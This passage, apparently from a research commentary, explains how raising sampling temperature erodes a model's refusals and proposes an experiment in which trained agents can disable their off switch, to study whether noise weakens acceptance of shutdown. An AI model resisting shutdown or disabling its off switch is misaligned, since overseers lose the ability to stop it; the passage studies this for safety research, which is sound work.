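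This is expected from the arithmetic. If a model gives 99% of the probability to a token that begins a refusal and 1% to one that begins an answer, a sampling temperature of 2 raises the probability of the answer token to about 9%. The same noise would presumably weaken a trained habit of accepting shutdown as well as a habit of resisting it. The paper's remedy preserves refusals much better, while 98% to 100% of the other responses remain non-refusals, so a designer may be able to keep the noise away from decisions where safety depends on precision.

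A direct test would train otherwise identical agents with an entropy reward, one-step regularization or a KL penalty, each at several temperatures. Every agent would need to be able to disable its off switch, have some experience of what the switch does, and have a task it could complete equally well without disabling the switch.
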